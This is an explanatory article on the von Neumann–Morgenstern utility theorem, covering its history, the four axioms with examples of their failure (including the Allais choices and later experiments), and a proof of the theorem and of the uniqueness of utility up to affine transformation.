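# The von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility Theorem: Its Origin, Four Axioms and Proof

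## What problem was the theorem meant to solve?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose. It concerns gambles whose probabilities the chooser knows. If a person's preferences among such gambles meet four conditions, called axioms, then each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

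The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. Utility was a side issue for them, but they needed numerical payoffs for their games. Most economists of the day thought that utility could not provide such numbers, so von Neumann and Morgenstern used part of the first chapter to argue that it could.

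### Lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a final result that a person may get, such as tea, coffee or milk. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. Getting tea for certain is also a lottery, in which tea has probability one.

A lottery can be a prize in another lottery. If p and q are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q gives lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. For example, if p is tea for certain, q is an even chance of coffee or milk, and α = 0.4, the mixture gives tea with probability 0.4, coffee with probability 0.3 and milk with probability 0.3.

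A preference is a person's comparison of two lotteries, p and q. The notation p ≽ q means that the person finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q means that p is strictly better, and p ∼ q means that the two are equally good, which economists call indifference. A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

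Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), gives the example of a five-euro ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. The winner also gets the five euros back. Suppose the holiday has utility 60,000, losing five euros has utility −7, and not buying a ticket has utility zero. The expected utility of buying is then 60,000 × 0.0001 − 7 × 0.9999, or about −1, so a person who follows expected utility doesn't buy the ticket. If the holiday had utility 80,000 instead, the expected utility would be about +1 and the same person would buy it. The decision therefore depends on how numbers like 60,000 and −7 are determined.

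### Bernoulli's logarithm, and why economists gave it up

The first mathematicians to study gambling valued a gamble by its average payout in money, without using utility. Moscati recounts that in 1657 Christiaan Huygens valued an even chance of three or seven shillings at five shillings. This method gave an implausible answer for a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli devised with dice in 1713 and Gabriel Cramer simplified to coin tosses in 1728. In Cramer's version, the player wins one écu if tails comes up on the first toss, two écus if it first comes up on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds half an écu to the average, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average prize is infinite, yet nobody sensible would pay more than a small sum to play.

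Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, gave the best-known answer in 1738. He supposed that a small gain brings satisfaction in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth, and doubling a fortune adds the same amount of utility whatever its size. Taking logarithms of the prizes alone, for simplicity, the coin game has the same expected utility as two écus in the hand. (Bernoulli used the player's whole fortune, so a rich player should pay more than a poor one.)

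This is already expected utility, with the same formula as in 1944. But Bernoulli assumed both the logarithm and the rule that a sensible person ranks gambles by the average logarithm, rather than deriving them from people's preferences. Economists took up the theory in the 1870s, and most accepted it, with reservations, until the 1910s. By the early 1940s, according to Moscati, it had few supporters left.

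In the meantime, economists had changed their minds about utility. Vilfredo Pareto and later writers, among them John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, found that they could explain consumer demand without measuring satisfaction. They used indifference curves. An indifference curve is a line on a chart through every combination of bread and wine that a consumer finds exactly as good as some given basket. The consumer buys the basket on the best curve the budget allows, and it makes no difference whether successive curves are labelled 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 1,000. Such labels are called ordinal utilities. They show only the order of preference, so any increasing transformation of them works as well. As Hicks wrote in 1939, "we start off from the indifference map alone; nothing more can be allowed".

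Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the ordinalist view restricted the idea of preference as well as that of utility. On this view, a person can rank hot chocolate above coffee and tea above herbal tea, but it is meaningless to ask whether the first preference is stronger than the second.

Some economists wanted to make differences in utility meaningful. Pareto had remarked in passing that a consumer might compare the change from one option to another with a second such change, though he thought these comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange tried to build on this remark in 1934, but his proof was faulty. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt found axioms for comparisons between pairs of options that do yield a numerical utility. Such a utility is cardinal, which means that the ratios between its differences are meaningful, so u can be replaced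 only by a positive affine transformation of itself, au + b with a > 0. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) shows that the modern notion of cardinal utility took shape during the ordinal revolution, though at first under other names.

People's choices show how they rank options. But Allen objected to Lange in 1935 that choices don't show how the strengths of two preferences compare, which an economist could learn only by introspection or by asking people. Most of his colleagues probably shared this objection, and any new case for numerical utility had to answer it.

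### Why games needed more than an order

Von Neumann had been working on games of strategy since the 1920s, and analysing even simple ones involves average payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. A player with a predictable habit loses to an opponent who spots it, so each does best to choose at random. In 1928 von Neumann proved that in every two-person game with finitely many strategies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a best way of randomising, as judged by its average payoff.

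Ordinal payoffs are not enough to determine how often a player should choose each move. Suppose that in matching pennies a match on heads pays the first player 2, a match on tails pays 1, and a mismatch loses the player 1. The first player should then show heads two times in five, which secures an average of 0.2 per round whatever the opponent does. If the prize for matching on heads rises from 2 to 3, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the best frequency of heads drops to one in three. An ordinalist treats 2 and 3 as equally good labels for the top outcome, and so cannot tell the player which frequency to use.

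Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem at first by letting money stand in for utility. They called their standpoint "mainly opportunistic" and assumed that everyone in the economy pursues a single monetary good, identical "even in the quantitative sense" with whatever satisfaction each person wants. An ordinalist reader would have objected to the word "quantitative", which they set out to defend in section 3 of the first chapter.

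### From an order to a scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended numerical utility by comparing it with temperature. People could feel that one body was warmer than another long before anyone could state by how much, and any numbers that rose with warmth would then have served as a scale. The study of gases narrowed the choice to scales that differ only in zero and unit, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero as well. Precise measurements of heat were, in their words, "the outcome and not the antecedents of the mathematical theory". They granted that preference by itself gives only an order, and that indifference curves are the right tool when nothing more is known, but the history of temperature had taught them not to rule out learning more.

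Utility needed something to serve the purpose that gases had served for temperature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered Pareto's comparison of steps and agreed that it would work mathematically. They rejected it for much the same reason as Allen, because they did not think anyone could observe such comparisons reproducibly. They proposed mixtures of outcomes, or gambles, instead. They argued that a person who can choose between two outcomes can also choose between an outcome and a gamble, and that people in business do so all the time.

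Their example is a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is larger, we can offer the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a gamble with an even chance of tea or milk. Someone who keeps the coffee evidently minds moving down to milk more than they welcome moving up to tea, so their preference for coffee over milk is the larger one. If they take the gamble, their preference for tea over coffee is larger.

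This avoids Allen's objection because the observer needs only a person's choice between two options, not an introspective report of how strongly they prefer one to the other. The inference assumes that the person weighs the two steps by their probabilities and nothing else. A person who dislikes uncertainty might keep the coffee for that reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented the inference as a plausible basis for a numerical estimate, and the example supports little more than that.

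Changing the odds turns the comparison into a measurement. If the glass is certain to hold milk, the person keeps the coffee, and if it is certain to hold tea, the person takes the glass. Somewhere in between there should be a probability α of tea at which the two offers are equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed to use this α as the ratio of two preferences, that for coffee over milk and that for tea over milk. The expected utility formula gives the same answer. Indifference means that

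u(coffee) = α u(tea) + (1−α) u(milk),

and rearranging gives

α = [u(coffee) − u(milk)] / [u(tea) − u(milk)].

If we assign milk a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, which sets the zero and unit of the scale, the utility of coffee is α.

The procedure so far could produce conflicting numbers. Suppose the person prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. One could place cocoa on the scale directly, using a gamble between milk and tea. One could also use a gamble between coffee and tea, then calculate cocoa's position from coffee's. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the two results agree, or that the numbers correctly predict choices between more complicated lotteries. Guaranteeing both requires conditions on the preferences and a proof that those conditions suffice.

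### Probability, and some earlier results

Measuring utility this way also requires probabilities that are already numerical. If a probability were only a person's private estimate, utility would be measured using a quantity that was itself poorly defined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore interpreted probability as long-run frequency. In a footnote, they said that a reader who objected could axiomatise probability and preference together, but they left that for another occasion. The statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage did this kind of work in 1954.

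Frank Ramsey had in fact sketched one in "Truth and Probability", an essay published in 1931, after his death, which derives both degrees of belief and utilities from preferences among gambles. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), trace the mathematics of expected utility to 1930 papers by Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov on generalised averages. To compute such an average, one transforms the numbers with an increasing function u, takes the ordinary mean and transforms the result back. If the average is interpreted as the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as a lottery, u is a utility function, although neither paper was about preferences.

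### The editions of 1944, 1947 and 1953

The first edition (1944) contained the axioms without the proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed numerical utility there at some length, though mostly qualitatively, and promised to publish the proof in a journal, but never did. In the preface to the second edition (1947), signed in September 1946, they wrote that they had found it "more convenient to add it as an Appendix". They did not explain why they had originally left it out. The most likely reason is that it was a detour, since they had told readers early on that the difficulties of the notion of utility were not among the book's main concerns. Writers who cite the 1944 edition for the proof are therefore citing the wrong edition, and a copy of chapter I that refers to this appendix must date from 1947 or later, even if it is labelled 1944.

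The theorem puzzled economists who were used to ordinalism. According to Baccelli and Mongin, some thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought back the measurable satisfaction of the nineteenth century, others that they had found a new cardinal utility, and still others that their utility was ordinal after all. The word "utility" added to the confusion. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a name*, Morgenstern realised that it suggested a link with earlier economics that did not exist, but neither man could think of a better label. The debate also led economists to return to Bernoulli's 1738 essay, though few of them could read the Latin.

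By 1953, the literature on utility had grown enough that von Neumann and Morgenstern included a reading list in a new preface to the third edition. They corrected only misprints in the text itself. They also used the preface to respond to the discussion of an "independence axiom", which other economists had by then made explicit and which does not appear by name in the book's own list of axioms.

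## What do the four axioms say, and what happens without each?

Modern textbooks list independence by name, alongside completeness, transitivity and continuity. They start from a finite set of outcomes and a person's preferences among all the lotteries over them. Only ≽ is basic here: p ≻ q means that p ≽ q holds without q ≽ p, and p ∼ q that both hold. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both.
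- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.
- Independence: for any p, q and r, and any α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

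p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery p, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. Another function represents the same preferences if and only if it is a positive affine transformation of u.

Papers state continuity in different ways. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) requires some mixture of p and r to be exactly as good as q. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) states the axiom in terms of closed sets. All these versions are equivalent given the other three axioms.

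Deriving the utility function u from the axioms is hard. Proving the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easy because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. The converse is also the useful direction for testing the axioms, because it implies that no utility function fits the preferences of a person who violates even one of them.

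### Completeness

If a preference is just whatever a person would choose, completeness holds almost automatically, since someone who has to take one of two lotteries will take one. Completeness is less obvious if preferences are states of mind that explain choices, because a person might pick a lottery without judging it at least as good as the other.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought a theory was possible without assuming that people always can, but that it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They considered this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

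For example, suppose a host has to order one drink for two guests, Ann and Ben. Ann's utilities are 3 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for milk. Ben's are 1 for tea, 3 for coffee and 0 for milk. The host finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for both guests. The host then prefers both tea and coffee to milk, but can't rank tea against coffee.

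Being unable to rank tea and coffee is different from being indifferent between them. A gamble that gives coffee with probability 0.99 and milk otherwise is worse than coffee for both guests, so a host who was indifferent between tea and coffee would have to prefer tea to the gamble. But Ben still prefers the gamble to tea, so the host still can't rank the gamble and tea.

The host's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence. Whether they satisfy continuity depends on the version of the axiom. The closed-set version requires that if mixtures of p and q are at least as good as r for a sequence of values of α approaching a limit, the mixture at the limit is also at least as good as r. The same must hold when r is at least as good as the mixtures. The host's preferences meet both requirements because each guest's expected utility changes continuously with α.

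The host fails the version of continuity in the list above, however. The host prefers coffee to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of tea and otherwise milk, because Ann's expected utility is 1 either way and Ben does better with coffee. The host also prefers the gamble to milk. Continuity therefore requires the host to prefer some mixture of coffee and milk to the gamble. But any chance of milk makes the mixture worth less than 1 to Ann, so the host no longer prefers it.

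Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. His strict version of continuity requires that, whenever p ≻ q, p stays better than q after a small enough chance of any third lottery is mixed into it. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes are transitive and satisfy independence, every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the person isn't indifferent among all of them. If these preferences satisfy any two of completeness, closed-set continuity and strict continuity, they also satisfy the third. So a person who accepts independence and both kinds of continuity, which may look like technical conditions, has already accepted completeness.

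Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered completeness the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the gamble if the odds are reversed, but is unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good. This is a difficulty for von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility, which relies on those break-even odds.

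Aumann showed that much of the theory still holds. Under suitable conditions there is still a utility function whose expected value is higher for p whenever p ≻ q, and equal whenever p ∼ q. For the host, the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities works, giving tea and coffee 4 each and milk 0. Counting Ann double also works, and gives tea 7 and coffee 5. But one can't tell from either set of numbers that the host can't rank tea against coffee, so one can't recover the preferences from the utility function. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the original theorems, which was false as stated but holds under stronger assumptions.

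*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows how to recover the preferences by using a set of utility functions instead of just one. It proves that if a preference satisfies the other standard axioms, with continuity stated as a closedness condition, there is a set of utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value as q. Every incomplete preference of this kind therefore works like the host's, as if a committee were deciding only by unanimous vote.

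In a 2002 draft with the same title, written under the pseudonym Manolo Sr., they presented this as a way to carry out von Neumann and Morgenstern's suggestion. Aumann had written of that suggestion, "it is not clear to me how this approach can be worked out". The set of functions is unique only in a loose sense. For example, adding a third guest whose utilities are twice Ann's plus Ben's would change nothing, because this guest agrees whenever Ann and Ben do.

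### Transitivity

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. A utility function would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(milk) > u(tea), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

The usual argument that such a cycle is irrational is that it lets others take the person's money through a series of trades. If the person has milk and will pay a cent for each improvement, we can sell them coffee for the milk, then tea for the coffee, then milk for the tea. They end up with the milk they started with and three cents less. This is a fairly good reason to avoid cycles, though it assumes that the person accepts each trade without looking ahead to the next.

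I think indifference gives transitivity more trouble than strict preference does.

Denti gives the example of a person who finds two sums of money equally good whenever they differ by no more than a tiny amount, such as a cent. Zero dollars is then as good as one cent, one cent is as good as two, and so on, so transitivity implies that zero is as good as a billion dollars. Someone who is indifferent to each extra cent but prefers a billion dollars to nothing therefore violates the axiom. One can defend transitivity by replying that an extra cent is slightly better even if nobody notices it, but this assumes that people can prefer one amount to another without feeling any difference between them.

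### Continuity

Someone who always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of death, and considers money only when those chances are equal, violates continuity. This person prefers gaining ten euros to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying. Continuity therefore requires that they prefer some mixture of ten euros and death to staying alive with nothing gained. They prefer no such mixture, because any chance of death, however small, outweighs the ten euros.

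No single utility function can reproduce this. Let g be the utility gained by moving from nothing to ten euros, and d the utility lost by moving from nothing to death. If the chance of death is ε, the gamble's expected utility exceeds that of getting nothing by

(1−ε)g − εd,

which is positive whenever ε is less than g/(g + d). Making death a million times as bad as ten euros is good only lowers the acceptable risk to about one in a million. Unless d is infinite, some risk is always small enough.

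The main argument for continuity is that people do accept such risks. They cross busy roads to save a few euros, and most of them wouldn't call this irrational. Blume and colleagues connect the axiom with a broader assumption in economics, that a person will always give up a little of one good for enough of another. They also report the criticism that economists may have adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. Continuity is hard to test because no single refusal can refute it. A person who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for ten euros may still accept a one-in-a-billion risk, as the axiom requires.

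Without continuity, several utility functions ranked in order of importance can still represent the preferences, as the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected value on the top-ranked function, and the next function matters only if there is a tie. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by first letter, then by second, and so on. In the example, the top function gives 0 to death and 1 to every outcome in which the person lives, and the next function measures money.

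With n outcomes, n − 1 functions are always enough. The probabilities add up to one, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely, and each new function that breaks ties uses up at least one of these degrees of freedom. With infinitely many outcomes, the list of functions may have to be infinite. The lower-ranked functions are also less fixed than an ordinary utility function. Adding any multiple of the top function to the money function leaves the ranking unchanged, because the money function matters only when two lotteries tie on the top function.

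Economists have used such preferences to describe more ordinary goals than avoiding death. Blume and colleagues describe John Chipman's model of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. Chipman offered another model, in which the investor first maximises the chance of reaching a target level of wealth, to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also mentioned lexicographic utility near the end of their book.

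### Independence

Suppose you prefer tea to coffee and can choose between two tickets. Each gives milk with probability one half. Otherwise, the first gives tea and the second gives coffee. Independence requires you to prefer the first ticket, whatever you think of milk.

A similar rule would be wrong for goods that people use together. Whether someone would rather get a left shoe or a right shoe depends on which one they already own, and the value of apples may fall as a person gets more pears. But a lottery never delivers both of its parts, so if the ticket gives milk, there is no tea for the milk to improve or spoil. Fishburn and Wakker find this argument in von Neumann and Morgenstern, who stressed that the alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive" and so can't complement each other.

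The same argument convinced the economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated to accept independence. Savage first persuaded him with an argument about bets, but in the summer of 1950 Samuelson decided that mutual exclusiveness was the more convincing reason. Savage illustrated the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should then buy it without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

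The argument shows that the prizes can't interact once the person has them, but not that a person's feelings about one prize are unaffected by what else might have happened. Getting nothing may be worse for someone who gave up a certain million than for someone who was always likely to get nothing. An advocate of independence can reply that "nothing, after giving up a million" is a different outcome from "nothing" and should have its own utility. But if outcomes may include such feelings without limit, almost any pair of choices can satisfy the axiom.

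The words "exactly when" in the axiom also matter. Someone might find all lotteries between tea and milk equally good if they contain any chance of tea, and better than milk for certain. This preference is complete and transitive. It satisfies the listed form of continuity because it has only two levels, and mixing two lotteries with a third never reverses p ≽ q. But no expected utility fits it, because a half chance of tea can't be as good as tea unless tea and milk have the same utility. Independence excludes this preference only when applied from the mixtures back to the original lotteries. Mixing tea and milk each in equal parts with tea gives tea for certain and a half chance of tea. These are equally good to this person, so the axiom would require tea and milk to be equally good as well.

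### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. It consists of two choices. One is between

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01

and the other is between

- C: 1 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing
- D: 5 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

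Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and D over C, because 0.10 and 0.11 seem nearly the same and 5 million is much more than 1 million. Under expected utility, preferring A to B means that

u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1M) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5M) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M) + 0.89 u(0),

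and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M).

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of u. Assuming the person is more cautious about money only changes u, so it doesn't remove the contradiction.

Allais put problems of this kind to Savage at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own principle. On reflection Savage changed them, and in 1954 he wrote that he had corrected an error. He pictured the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

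| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Only tickets 1 to 11 can affect either choice, and on those tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Savage concluded that a person who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Allais thought the original pattern reasonable. In his view, tickets 12 to 100 do matter in the choice between A and B, because they are part of what makes the million certain.

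If Savage was right that the pattern is a mistake, people should give it up once they understand the argument. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 by showing people an argument against whichever answers they had given, and found that violations persisted. But they had only 29 participants, and the choices were hypothetical.

A later online experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments averaging about 13 euros. At first, 87 participants followed Savage's principle and 60 violated it, split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse. Those who had violated the principle then read Savage's argument, those who had followed it read Allais's, and everyone chose again. After reading these arguments, 32 of the 60 violators followed the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it now violated it. The number of violations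 hardly changed, from 60 to 61, but 50 now fitted Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that reflection generally leads people to accept independence. They are weaker evidence that people reject it, because some participants may have misunderstood the argument or followed the advice they were shown, and the stakes were far below a million.

In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow before giving them any choices to make. About 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of these people then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. People seem to like the principle in the abstract more than its consequences in Allais's problems,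 and the two experiments differ mainly in whether they presented the principle or the problems first.

Economists who want to allow for Allais's pattern usually keep part of independence. As Fishburn and Wakker explain, one family of theories keeps it only for mixtures of lotteries that are equally good, and another only for lotteries whose outcomes fall in the same order from worst to best. Both families still rank lotteries by a number, but that number is no longer simply the average of the outcomes' utilities. Their inventors meant them mainly to describe how people choose, and left open whether people ought to choose that way.

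## How is the theorem proved, and what do the numbers mean?

The proof replaces each lottery with an equally good gamble between only two outcomes, the best and the worst. These gambles are easy to compare, because the better one has the higher chance of the best outcome.

Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and finds coffee exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk. The person has to choose between two lotteries:

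| Lottery | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| q | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Lottery p gives a higher chance of tea, but q gives a lower chance of milk. We can compare them by replacing the coffee in each with the gamble that is equally good. In p, the 0.2 chance of coffee becomes an extra 0.14 chance of tea and an extra 0.06 chance of milk, so p is as good as a 0.64 chance of tea and milk otherwise. In q, the 0.6 chance of coffee becomes an extra 0.42 chance of tea and an extra 0.18 chance of milk, which brings the chance of tea to 0.72. The person should therefore choose q.

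Utilities of 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for milk give the same answer. The expected utility of p is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and that of q is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of tea in the gamble between tea and milk that the person likes equally well.

This calculation assumed that a matching gamble exists, that swapping it in leaves the lottery equally good, and that a higher chance of tea is better. The proof derives all three from the axioms.

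### Building the utility function

The independence axiom is stated for ≽, but applying it to p against q and then to q against p shows that the same rule holds for strict preference and indifference. So if p ≻ q and both are mixed with r in the same proportion, the first mixture is strictly better than the second, and if p ∼ q, the two mixtures are equally good.

There are finitely many outcomes, so by completeness and transitivity at least one of them, b, is at least as good as all the others, and at least one, w, is no better than any other. Every lottery ranks between b and w. If we replace one of a lottery's outcomes with b, the rest of the lottery stays the same, so by independence the new lottery is at least as good as the old one. Replacing the remaining outcomes one at a time ends with b for certain, so by transitivity b is at least as good as the original lottery. The same argument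 with w shows that no lottery is worse than w.

If b ∼ w, the person is indifferent among all lotteries, so a utility function that gives every outcome the same number represents their preferences. The rest of the proof assumes b ≻ w. Let m(α) stand for the mixture αb + (1−α)w, so that m(1) is b and m(0) is w.

The next fact to prove is monotonicity: if α > β, then m(α) ≻ m(β). Mixing b and w each with w, in the proportion α to 1−α, turns b ≻ w into m(α) ≻ w, by independence. That settles the case β = 0. If β is greater than 0, m(β) is itself a mixture of m(α) and w:

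m(β) = (β/α) m(α) + (1 − β/α) w.

For example, m(0.3) is a coin toss between m(0.6) and w. Likewise, m(β) is m(α) with some risk of getting w instead. Since m(α) ≻ w, independence implies that m(α) is better than m(β).

Monotonicity means that a lottery p can be exactly as good as m(α) for at most one α. Proving that such an α exists requires continuity. The weights α at which p ≽ m(α) include 0, because p ≽ w. Let s be the supremum of these weights, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Monotonicity and transitivity then give p ≻ m(α) for every α below s, and completeness gives m(α) ≻ p for every α above s. The remaining step is to rule out a strict preference between p and m(s).

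Suppose first that p ≻ m(s). Then s is less than 1, because p isn't better than b. Since 1 lies above s, we have b ≻ p ≻ m(s), so by continuity some mixture of b and m(s) is worse than p. But this mixture gives b a weight greater than s, so it is better than p, which is a contradiction.

Suppose instead that m(s) ≻ p. Then s > 0, because p isn't worse than w. Since w puts weight 0 on b, which is less than s, p ≻ w. By continuity, some mixture of m(s) and w is still better than p. But this mixture puts less weight than s on b, so it is also worse than p, again a contradiction. Since neither p nor m(s) is better than the other, p ∼ m(s) by completeness.

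The length of this step depends on how continuity is worded. Denti uses the closed-set version, in which the weights at which m(α) is at least as good as p form one closed set, and the weights at which p is at least as good as m(α) form another. Together these sets cover the interval from 0 to 1, and two non-empty closed sets that cover an interval must overlap. At any weight in the overlap, m(α) and p are equally good.

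Now define U(p) as the one weight at which p ∼ m(U(p)). By transitivity, p ≽ q exactly when m(U(p)) ≽ m(U(q)), and by monotonicity this holds exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q). So U ranks all lotteries in order of preference.

This is not yet expected utility, which also requires U to average over mixtures. Take a mixture λp + (1−λ)q. By independence, replacing p with m(U(p)) leaves it equally good, and so does replacing q with m(U(q)). The result is a gamble between b and w, in which b has probability λU(p) + (1−λ)U(q). Only one weight matches any lottery, so

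U(λp + (1−λ)q) = λU(p) + (1−λ)U(q).

Finally, let u(x) be the value of U for the lottery that gives x for certain. Every lottery can be built by mixing in its outcomes one at a time, so applying the equation repeatedly gives U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x).

For the converse, suppose a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x). Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for numbers. Independence holds because mixing p and q with the same r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α, which doesn't change its sign. For continuity, suppose p ≻ q ≻ r. A mixture of p and r with nearly all its weight on p has an expected utility close to that of p, and therefore above that of q. A mixture with nearly all its weight on r has an expected utility below that of q.

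### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Suppose another function v also represents the person's preferences through its expected value. Each outcome x is exactly as good as a gamble giving b with probability u(x) and w otherwise, so v has to assign both the same expected value:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)] u(x) + v(w).

The number in square brackets is positive because b ≻ w, so v is a positive affine transformation of u. Since this holds for every function that represents the preferences, any two such functions are positive affine transformations of each other. Conversely, replacing u with au + c multiplies every expected utility by a and then adds c, which preserves their order when a is positive.

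Uniqueness is also useful when there is no best outcome, such as when money prizes have no upper limit. Denti fixes the utilities of two lotteries at 0 and 1, builds a function on each wider range of lotteries that contains both, and shows that these functions agree wherever their ranges of lotteries overlap.

The drinks show what goes wrong under a transformation that isn't affine:

| | u | 20u + 10 | u² |
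|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Coffee | 0.7 | 24 | 0.49 |
| Milk | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected value of p | 0.64 | 22.8 | 0.598 |
| Expected value of q | 0.72 | 24.4 | 0.594 |

All three columns rank tea above coffee and coffee above milk, so an ordinalist would accept any of them. But squaring the utilities puts p ahead of q. Lottery q replaces a 0.2 chance of tea and a 0.2 chance of milk in p with a 0.4 chance of coffee, so q is better exactly when the step in utility from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea. Under u, the step from milk to coffee is 0.7 and the step from coffee to tea is 0.3. After squaring, they are 0.49 and 0.51.

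The affine transformation keeps the ratio of the two steps. The step from coffee to tea is 3/7 the size of the step from milk to coffee under u, and 6/14, which is the same ratio, under 20u + 10. The transformation does change the ratios of the utilities themselves. Tea has about 1.43 times the utility of coffee under u and 1.25 times under 20u + 10, so it is meaningless to call tea "1.43 times as good".

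### The ratio as a rate of exchange

The ratio of 3 to 7 describes how the person trades one probability against another. Replacing a 0.10 chance of coffee with a 0.07 chance of tea and a 0.03 chance of milk leaves the person exactly as well off as before, whatever the original lottery was.

The economist Jacob Marschak drew this in 1950 as a triangle. Each point in it is a lottery over three outcomes, with the probability of the worst outcome measured to the right and that of the best measured upwards. As the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Early Debates* explains, independence makes the indifference curves in this triangle straight and parallel. They are straight because a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. They are parallel because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the line between them without turning it. Their slope is

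[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)],

which for the drinks is 7/3.

In the triangle, the line from Allais's option A to B has the same length and direction as the line from C to D, so a person with parallel indifference curves who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Someone who chooses A and D must have steeper curves near A than near D, and some of Allais's successors proposed that people's curves do fan out.

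The averaging formula makes u cardinal. Squaring the expected utilities of p and q gives about 0.41 and 0.52, which still puts q first. Any increasing transformation of U ranks the lotteries correctly, so as a ranking of lotteries U is ordinal in Hicks's sense. Squaring can change the ranking only when it is applied to the outcomes' utilities before they are averaged.

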